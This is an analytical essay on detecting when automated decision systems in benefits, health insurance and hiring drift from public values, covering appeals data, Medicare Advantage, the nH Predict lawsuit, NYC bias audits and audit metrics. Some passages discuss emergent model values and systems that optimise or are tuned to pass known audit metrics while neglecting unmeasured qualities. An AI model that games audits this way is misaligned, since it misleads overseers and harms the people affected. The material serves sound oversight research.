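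Some questions have no legally correct answer, and public opinion is the natural standard for them. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel, 2026) compares what chatbots and members of the public consider "reasonable" in 25 situations, such as how late a construction project may run or how much notice a landlord should give before entering. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that the answers were broadly similar, but that the chatbots disagreed less than people did and often gave government agencies and corporations more leeway than they gave individuals. The chatbots' answers were also closer to those of older, white, male and college-educated respondents. If an agency used such a model to judge whether its own delays were reasonable, the extra leeway would be a shift of weights within lawful discretion, like the one that lost Ana her place.

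An agency that discovers such a tilt might try to correct it by instructing the model. A study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim, whose abstract is reproduced in Roth (2026), *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, tested this with moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian", meaning that it chose the best total outcome, and it essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds, which treat some acts as wrong whatever their results. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two approaches when told to. Of four models from other companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human respondents. The researchers concluded that instructions cannot yet fully align a model's advice with the convictions of the population or its legislators.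 Trolley problems differ greatly from benefit claims, but the result is a good reason to test a corrected system instead of assuming that the instruction worked.

Models can also be better than people at working out what others want. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% accurate when the parties had agreed to something unusual, though they still did better than every human group. An applicant with unusual circumstances might reasonably worry about that drop in accuracy.

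Arbel and Hoffman designed the test partly to answer critics who argue that legal meaning has no accessible "ground truth" to check a model against. A hidden contract term provides one, but no such answer exists for how much need should count against savings. Arbel and Hoffman also cite Jonathan Choi's finding that models' legal judgements are highly sensitive to prompt wording and the choice of model.

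That sensitivity raises the question of whether models have stable criteria at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for a model's choices. On this scale, each outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

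$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that value systems emerge in training without anyone specifying them. They also report that shifting a model's preferences towards those of a citizen assembly reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios.

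This is evidence about stated preferences, and a model might rank outcomes coherently in a questionnaire but use other criteria when it processes claims. Combining both orders would also make a model that always picked the first option look indifferent, when it was responding to the layout. If the finding carries over to real decisions, overseers could measure a coherent criterion more easily than a scattered one, but its errors would be less likely to cancel out.

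### Finding a changed criterion in the records

Suppose an agency denied 10% of applications last year and 11% this year. To tell whether this is more than chance, an analyst needs enough decisions from each year. The standard formula for the number is

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1 = 0.10$ and $p_2 = 0.11$. The first $z$, 1.960, keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if nothing has changed. The second, 0.842, gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The required sample is about 14,750 decisions from each year.

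A legal-aid lawyer who sees 200 applicants a year could not reliably detect the change from her own cases. She would expect 20 denials at the old rate and 22 at the new one, and chance alone often moves the number by four in either direction. But in a million decisions a year, the change means 10,000 more denials, which is about 23 times the standard error of the difference between two such years. The agency would have denied 100,000 people anyway, so if the change only added denials, about one denial in eleven is new. None of the new denials looks unusual, and the letters don't show which ones they are.

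Smaller changes need far more data, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference:

| Denial rate moves from 10% to | Decisions needed from each period |
|---|---|
| 15% | About 680 |
| 11% | About 14,750 |
| 10.5% | About 57,800 |
| 10.1% | About 1.4 million |

Slow drift is easy to miss because small changes take large samples to detect. If the rate rises by a tenth of a point each month, an analyst who compares each month with the one before needs about 1.4 million decisions a month to detect the first rise. After ten months, an analyst who kept the original month as a baseline needs only about 14,750 decisions from that month and the same number from the latest one. A change that affects a small group is also hard to detect. If a one-point rise affects only the 5% of applicants who live in one county, the analyst needs 14,750 decisions from that county, or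 about 295,000 overall, in each period.

A real change in the denial rate may come from a change in who applied, not in how the agency decides. Suppose the agency denies 5% of simple applications and 25% of complicated ones. If a quarter of applications are complicated, the overall denial rate is 10%. If that share rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 11%, even though the agency treats every application as before. An analyst should compare denial rates within each type of case, or otherwise adjust for who applied.

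The weights can also change without affecting the denial rate. The home-care programme has a fixed number of places, so if the number of applicants stays the same, so does the denial rate, even when new weights mean that Ben is approved instead of Ana. An overseer would have to look at who gets the places to detect the change, because what an audit can find depends largely on what the auditors choose to measure.

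With software, the agency can avoid the problem of case mix by running the old and new versions of the model on the same 10,000 files and listing every applicant whose result changes. If last year's caseworkers decided those files again, their memories and habits would affect the results. Narayanan, though sceptical of fairness metrics as a goal, observes that bias is easier to quantify in centralised automated systems than in traditional ones. The comparison requires the agency to have kept the old version, which may be hard if a vendor hosts the model and has retired it. It also shows only that the criterion changed, and whether the change was an improvement depends on the standard.

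Someone also has to hold the records and be willing to share them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether offenders would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. The auditors had to estimate how results differed between demographic groups. Their estimates could become unreliable when the simulated organisations thinned out or anonymised individual records before sharing them. Summary statistics can be easier to share safely, since adding a little random noise can often protect privacy without distorting them much. An agency could therefore publish its monthly denial rate for each type of case at little risk to privacy. But Zaccour and colleagues note that organisations under audit mostly set the terms of access themselves. In the home-care example, the agency and its vendor have every file, while Ana's lawyer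 has only those of her own clients.

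## Appeals by the people affected

Ana can start by appealing. To correct the home-care ranking, and not only her own case, her appeal has to pass six stages. She has to receive notice of the decision, learn the reasons for it and file the appeal. A person then has to review her case and reverse the decision. Finally, somebody has to collect the reversed decisions, find what they have in common and change the criterion. Often nobody is responsible for that last stage.

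Medicare Advantage is a useful example because its insurers must report how many cases reach several of these stages. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. About 33 million members get it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member. A central concern is that these fixed payments may reward insurers for refusing care, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. Nearly all members need the insurer's advance approval, called prior authorisation, for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays.

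The health-policy organisation KFF analysed the insurers' reports. The percentages in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) give these approximate numbers:

| Requests in 2024 | Number | Per 100 denials |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 100 |
| Denied, no appeal | 3.63 million | 88.5 |
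| Denied, appealed | 472,000 | 11.5 |
| Appeal failed | 91,000 | 2.2 |
| Appeal succeeded in full or in part | 381,000 | 9.3 |

About 40 denials went unchallenged for every appeal that failed. The figures count requests, so one patient may appear several times. They also cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved, because insurers report only totals for each government contract.

### Notice and reasons

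A Medicare Advantage member who is refused care is told of the refusal, but learning the reason can be harder. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, shows how a patient might be kept from learning it. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued over nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the complaint. The tool compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how long the patient will need care, for example in a nursing facility. The families allege that UnitedHealth cut off payment on the predicted date, and that staff could not show the tool's reports to patients or doctors because the company treated the reports as proprietary.

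In the CBS News report *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a naviHealth spokesperson says the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and does not decide coverage. If the families are right, though, a patient could dispute the date without knowing that it came from a comparison with other people, and so would have no reason to argue that the comparison group was unsuitable. A visible sign of this failure might be appeals that discuss the patient's condition at length but never mention the comparison.

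### Filing, and the people who don't

Someone who is refused care can go without it, pay for it or appeal. Members or their doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. The rate varies from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. KFF's data don't show why most denials aren't appealed. Patients may be too ill to appeal, may not know they can, or may accept that the insurer was right.

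Insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that members appealed, but the other denials were not necessarily wrong at the same rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample. They are more likely to have a strong case, a determined doctor, or a missing document that they can now supply. Assuming that about 80% of the other denials were also wrong would therefore give an unreliable estimate of 2.9 million unchallenged wrongful denials in 2024.

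A 2022 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General gives a better estimate for an earlier year because it used a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and physicians reviewed the files, and the office estimated from their findings that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials that year.

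Both figures can be right. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and 62 of the people wrongly denied appeal and win, while 13 of the other 870 appeal and lose. Then 75 people have appealed (7.5%, as in 2019), and the reversal rate is 83%. Among the 925 who did not appeal, only 68, or about 7%, were wrongly denied.

These numbers are only an illustration, since an insurer may reverse a denial that was justified on the documents it first had. The bias could also be in the opposite direction in some programmes, because if the frailest patients have nobody to file for them, the unchallenged denials could include many of the worst mistakes. Nobody can tell from appeals alone, and even a small random sample of files is much more informative.

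The "90% error rate" that news stories often attach to nH Predict has the same problem. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the complaint bases this figure on the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are accurate, they are almost no evidence of how often the tool is wrong for policyholders who don't appeal.

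### Divergences that nobody appeals

Some departures from public values produce no appeals, however good the process is. Wrongful approvals are one example, since the people who benefit do not complain. Harm to third parties is another. When a child-protection tool wrongly rates a household as safe, the child will not file an appeal. Appeal rights usually belong to the person named in the decision, so relatives who have to look after a patient sent home too early may have no standing of their own.

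Small losses spread over many people also go unchallenged. KFF gives the example of an insurer approving 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. If a retrained model approved one fewer session than before for each of a million patients, and each session was worth $100, the patients would lose $100 million in total. But few of them would spend an afternoon appealing over $100.

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. A job applicant may never learn that a model ranked her too low for anyone to read her application. In the Dutch childcare affair, parents could contest a repayment demand, but officials did not tell them in the letter that a risk score had prompted the check.

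### What human reviewers add

Automation bias is the tendency of human reviewers to accept what an automated system recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that relied on human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He thought such policies could do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and shifting blame to whoever signs off its decisions. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

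Newer evidence is more mixed. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. They did not accept the scores blindly, but they may not have used the tool well either. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found signs that an algorithm shifted workers' attention to information that complemented its score. Its simulations suggest that workers and algorithm together would be fairer and more efficient than the algorithm alone. Other experiments have found that people follow an algorithm no more readily than a human expert, but that they may follow either one more readily when the advice fits a stereotype about the affected person's group. Reviewers who do this would miss errors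 that match such stereotypes, which are the most important ones to catch under anti-discrimination law.

Most of this research concerns people who see a score while making a first decision. An appeal reviewer also hears from someone who disputes the decision, and often sees new evidence. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most appealed denials, so their appeal reviewers evidently don't just defer to the first decision.

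The weak point may be the human review before the denial. Medscape reports that federal rules forbid insurers to rely on an algorithm instead of the patient's individual circumstances, and require a physician to review medical-necessity denials. Although these rules applied in 2024, insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities in June of that year, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Some of those reversals will reflect late paperwork, but it is unlikely that all of them do.

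A reviewer may also follow a model because their employer wants them to. The health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length projected by the nH Predict model (InsuranceNewsNet repeats the claim in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). For a patient projected to stay 20 days, 1% is about five hours. The goal may have applied to an average over many patients, which would leave more room for judgement in each case. Either way, training staff to resist automation bias would do little to relieve pressure from their employer.

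A low reversal rate is no more reassuring than a high one. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* that in the same month the insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. Where the rate was lower, the first decisions may have been better or the appeal reviewers may have deferred to them more, and the rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

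### Rights to a human and to an explanation

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards. Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

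Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency whose clerk signs every letter can argue that it does not apply. The courts have had to rule on how much human involvement is enough to take a decision outside the article.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids some of this difficulty. It gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for public benefits, credit and hiring. The right applies even if a clerk signs off on the decision, as long as the decision significantly affects the person in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for these systems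 to December 2027, so the right will have little practical effect before then.

If Ana lived in the EU, she could eventually use Article 86 to find out that the ranking depended on both need and savings. She probably wouldn't find out that the weights had changed, because the explanation would concern the decision about her, and the old weights played no part in it.

The United States has no general federal right like these, so people depend on the rules of particular programmes, such as the physician review in Medicare Advantage. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing body of state law that puts pressure on health insurers to show that AI complements human judgement in medical reviews.

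### The case for appeals

An appeal costs less than an audit or a lawsuit, and the patient only has to show that she needs the care. She doesn't have to know that nH Predict exists, or prove whether the denial came from a biased model, a clerk's mistake or a lost fax. In 2024, appeals changed the outcome of about 381,000 Medicare Advantage requests.

High reversal rates are also a public sign that denials deserve a closer look. In 2018 the inspector general reported that insurers had reversed about 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016. The random sample of 2019 denials followed, and then the 2026 reviews. This is roughly how fire-alarm oversight should work, with inspectors using complaints to decide where to look. Since January 2026 insurers have had to publish the shares of requests that they approve, deny and approve after an appeal, so outsiders can watch for changes without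 waiting for the inspector general.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the 2026 reviews disregarded missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials, as well as evidence that the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay vary widely. Missing documents are a fair reason not to treat every reversal as an admission of error. They would better explain the high rates for nursing facilities if there were evidence that paperwork was missing much more often there than for inpatient rehabilitation.

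### Pooling the reversals

If Ana wins her appeal, she gets a place, but the weights stay at 0.5 each, so the next applicant like her will still lose to one like Ben. To change that, the agency would have to record which version of the model ranked the applicant and what the reviewer saw differently for each reversal, then look for patterns. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop*, which summarises a report on AI in public benefits, lists this kind of structured feedback as one condition for effective human oversight. Robodebt continued despite hundreds of tribunal rulings against it because each ruling applied to a single debt.

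The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that supervises Medicare Advantage insurers, is the obvious body to do the pooling. But the totals it routinely collects don't show which service a patient requested or which contractor handled the request. The inspector general obtained these details from 19 insurers for one month, June 2024, and published the results two years later. Those insurers covered 29.3 million people, about 86% of all members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

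NaviHealth processed half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's. But patients appealed only 18% of these denials across the 19 insurers, so the other 82% stood. An insurer can reverse nearly every denial that patients appeal and still avoid paying for most of the care it refused. The HHS Office of Inspector General does not mention AI in its summary, and its figures concern admission, whereas the lawsuit over nH Predict is about when payment for a stay should end.

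The HHS inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and the inspector general's office lists it as unimplemented. As of March 2022, CMS had also not carried out a 2018 recommendation to improve its oversight of appeals data. KFF reports that CMS is running a pilot in 2026 to collect data by plan and service, and that it expects to extend this to all plans in 2027.

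If an agency pools the decisions that reviewers reversed and retrains its model on them, the new training data covers only people who appealed. The model may become more accurate for patients with persistent families but no more accurate for everyone else. The reversal rate would then fall, and the problem would appear to be solved. The agency could avoid this by adding a random sample of unchallenged denials to the training data.

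### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A class action can pool cases when a regulator does not. Members of the insurer Cigna are asking a California federal court to recognise a class of 3 million people in a suit over automated denials, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The nH Predict case began with two patients. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care, he lost his appeal, and he spent about $150,000 on care before he died. Dale Tetzloff, who had suffered a stroke, won an extension from 20 days to 40, though his doctor had recommended 100. Statistics that count partial reversals as successes would count an appeal like his as a success.

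In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims because federal law overrode them, but he let the contract claims go ahead. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise, in its description of members' coverage, that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents about nH Predict (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order covers documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, what savings the company expected, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise could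 have other causes, which is one reason the families also want records from before 2019.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations, most recently in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. Three days earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) had allowed it to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the families claim, among other things, that members overpaid for their insurance. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the Estate of Gene B. Lokken had objected that UnitedHealth could have raised the defence years earlier. The court has not yet certified a class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026), the magistrate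 judge, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a target of around 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial, four years after it began. The new defence has already moved one deadline, and others may move too.

Even a complete victory for the families might not reveal what determined the decisions. In its March order, the court excused UnitedHealth from producing nH Predict's source code, rules and data, and the medical guidelines behind it, because it was not persuaded that they mattered to a contract claim. A jury could find that the company broke its promise to have physicians make the decisions, and never consider whether the tool's predictions were any good.

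## Why audits find only what they were designed to measure

An auditor doesn't have to wait for Ana to complain, and can compare thousands of cases that no single applicant sees. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a check against standards fixed in advance. Most audits work this way, so somebody has to choose what to measure before anyone knows what has gone wrong. An *audit metric* is the quantity an auditor measures to decide whether a system passes, such as women's approval rate divided by men's.

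Since July 2023, for example, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of it.

### One audit from scope to consequence

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that job applicants are supposed to see. An employer with no report may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool is exempt, and outsiders can't tell which. Even a published audit covers one tool and leaves out the recruiters and other software that also affect who gets the job.

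The auditor then needs a standard. The New York audits cover sex and race or ethnicity but leave out age, disability and pregnancy, an omission that *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) connects with industry lobbying. They also don't test validity, meaning whether a tool picks people who would do the job well. A tool could fail badly at this and still treat men and women identically. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test validity. He mentions a video-interview tool that scored the same recording much higher after someone digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for English when she had answered only in German.

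In other fields, auditors have too much freedom to choose the standard. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", and the AI Now Institute warns that companies or their auditors could limit these audits to whatever threatens them least.

What auditors can find also depends on what they can access. An auditor who can only query a model can submit invented applications and record the results, but she needs internal documents to find out what the engineers trained it to predict. Some of the New York auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed.

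The sample may also be incomplete. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024, and many lacked demographic data for some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The law's metric is the *impact ratio*, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, so for women it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and ten of them advanced. The true ratio would be 0.67 if all 50 were women and 1 if they were all men.

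For tools that give scores, the auditor counts the people in each group who score above the median, though an employer may interview far fewer than half of the applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each score above the median, and the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity, but an employer who interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

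US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so no result counts as a failure. If it set one at 0.8, a ratio of 0.81 would pass just as a ratio of 1 would. In an early set of 386 published ratios, 96% were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues show that tools could often fall below 0.8 once applicants with missing data are taken into account. An organisation that knows the test in advance can also prepare a system to pass it.

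Employers publish the summaries on their own websites, and the researchers knew of no public collection kept by the city. Finding the reports took them hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results needed as a baseline for detecting slow drift.

Finally, somebody has to act on the audit report. Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), but they apply to missing audits and notices, because the law doesn't require any particular result. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called even this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff looked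 at 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. (Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144*, a vendor's guide, puts the city's count at zero.) The city had mostly waited for complaints. It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

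### What a pass rules out

New York could fix most of the problems with its audits by adding age and disability, requiring complete data, and setting and enforcing a threshold, but a more basic limit would remain.

Let $f$ be the rule a system applies in making decisions, and let $m_1, \dots, m_k$ be the audit metrics, each with a target $t_i$ and a tolerance $\tau_i$. The system passes if

$$|m_i(f) - t_i| \le \tau_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } k.$$

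Two systems that both pass an audit with tolerance $\tau_i$ on metric $i$ can differ by at most $2\tau_i$ on that metric, but by much more on any quantity that the metrics don't determine. A pass therefore limits divergence on the measured quantities, for the sample and period that the auditor examined. Retraining or the agency's incentives can still shift the system's behavior on the other quantities.

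Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit, 500 from each of two ethnic groups, and 300 people in each group are eligible. A fifth of applicants, eligible or not, send untidy paperwork, with pages out of order or a payslip missing. Two models each wrongly deny 60 eligible people and wrongly approve 20 ineligible ones, split evenly between the groups. The first model's mistakes are random, while the second wrongly denies only people with untidy paperwork.

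| | Random mistakes | Penalty for untidy paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Approval rate, group 1 | 56% | 56% |
| Approval rate, group 2 | 56% | 56% |
| Eligible and tidy, denied | 48 of 480 (10%) | 0 of 480 |
| Eligible and untidy, denied | 12 of 120 (10%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

An auditor who tests accuracy and parity between the groups can't tell these models apart. The second model denies half of the eligible people who struggle with forms, many of whom may be ill, move house often or have several employers. If untidy files take longer to process, an agency that rewards speed has a reason to prefer this model.

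A poor standard can make an audit more misleading. Suppose the auditor treats caseworkers' past decisions as correct, but the caseworkers had wrongly denied the same 60 people. The model that penalises untidy paperwork now scores 98%, because only its 20 wrong approvals count as mistakes. The model with random mistakes scores about 87%.

A pass is still useful because it rules out large differences between the two ethnic groups, which are often the main legal concern. But Caputo proposes that judges defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. That would give a pass legal weight, so what the auditors left out would matter a good deal. Searching inside a model for aims that nobody gave it is a different kind of test with its own limits.

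### Optimising an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what happens when a system keeps optimising an incomplete objective. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The system's objective depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and the system keeps improving that objective as far as possible.

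If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the system's objective ends up at its minimum. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the system can score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

That need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. For any level of utility $u$, however low, the system will eventually bring people below $u$ if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

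Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system, but the same formulas can describe a benefits office. Let $a$ be its speed, $b$ its accuracy, $c$ how easy it is to apply, and $d$ how much help it gives in difficult cases. Utility is $a+b+c+d$, and the budget requires $a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2 \le 100$. Suppose the office is slow and inaccurate but easy to apply to and helpful in difficult cases, at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, so utility is 16. A manager then tells the system to maximise speed plus accuracy. Utility rises at first, reaching 20 at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. But the system can still increase its score, so it continues until $c$ and $d$ reach zero, at about $(7.1, 7.1, 0, 0)$. Utility is now about 14, lower than at the start, while the measured score has risen from 2 to about 14. An auditor who checked only speed and accuracy would have reported an improvement every year.

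The theorem is about objectives, and an audit metric isn't always an objective. An agency usually has to reach a pass mark and has no reason to exceed it. It may also train a model once and leave it alone, whereas the theorem assumes that optimisation continues to the limit. Real attributes may not trade off as neatly as the theorem assumes, because a clearer form can improve both speed and accuracy. An audited agency still faces pressure in the same direction. If it wants savings and auditors check accuracy and parity, the easiest place to save is a quality that costs money and that auditors don't check. A system that optimises less does less damage, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among others that discuss limiting optimisation for this reason.

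Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies, both with counterparts in auditing. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant. An agency could approximate this by running each new version of a model on old files and justifying every kind of change in the results, though an attribute that nobody has listed is hard to hold constant. The other is to keep updating the objective to include the attributes people currently care about most. They prove that this improves outcomes step by step, as long as the system moves slowly relative to how fast people react and doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, auditors calculate the same ratios every year.

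### Evidence from health care and the Netherlands

The choice of metric decided the result for an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a proxy for need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients. It would therefore have passed an audit that compared the accuracy of its cost predictions by race.

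*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with patients' health. At the score that led to automatic selection for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

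*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But the researchers took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on national data for more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they built a version that predicted a mixture of cost and chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, or 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The outside researchers could find the fault because they had medical records as well as scores and thought to measure illness, and the company helped to correct it without a court order.

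After the childcare benefits affair, Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed further investigation. It used 15 characteristics and left out nationality, gender and age. In early tests the model still wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so engineers reweighted the training data until the gap had almost closed. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reported in 2025 that it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it.

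The metric was sensible, but the result on old cases didn't hold for new ones, perhaps because the new applicants were different. This is one of the better outcomes in this field, because the city measured again during the pilot and was willing to stop. An agency that relied only on the early tests would have continued to consider the model fair when it no longer met the same standard.

An audit can examine how an agency manages a system without examining what the system decides. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and administration, reviewed nine government algorithms for governance, data and model quality, privacy and information security. Six failed at least one of its basic requirements. The police, for example, did not check for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely. The Court found this without waiting for a complaint. But an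 agency could document its model, secure the data and name a responsible official, and still run the home-care ranking at 0.5 and 0.5.

### Ways to widen an audit

Auditors can respond by measuring more things. Once someone suspects that a system penalizes untidy paperwork, an auditor can easily test for it by submitting the same application twice, once neat and once untidy, and comparing the results. Related metrics also give some protection against faults that nobody has listed, but Obermeyer's case shows that this protection is limited. A test of cost missed a large disparity in illness, even though the two usually rise together.

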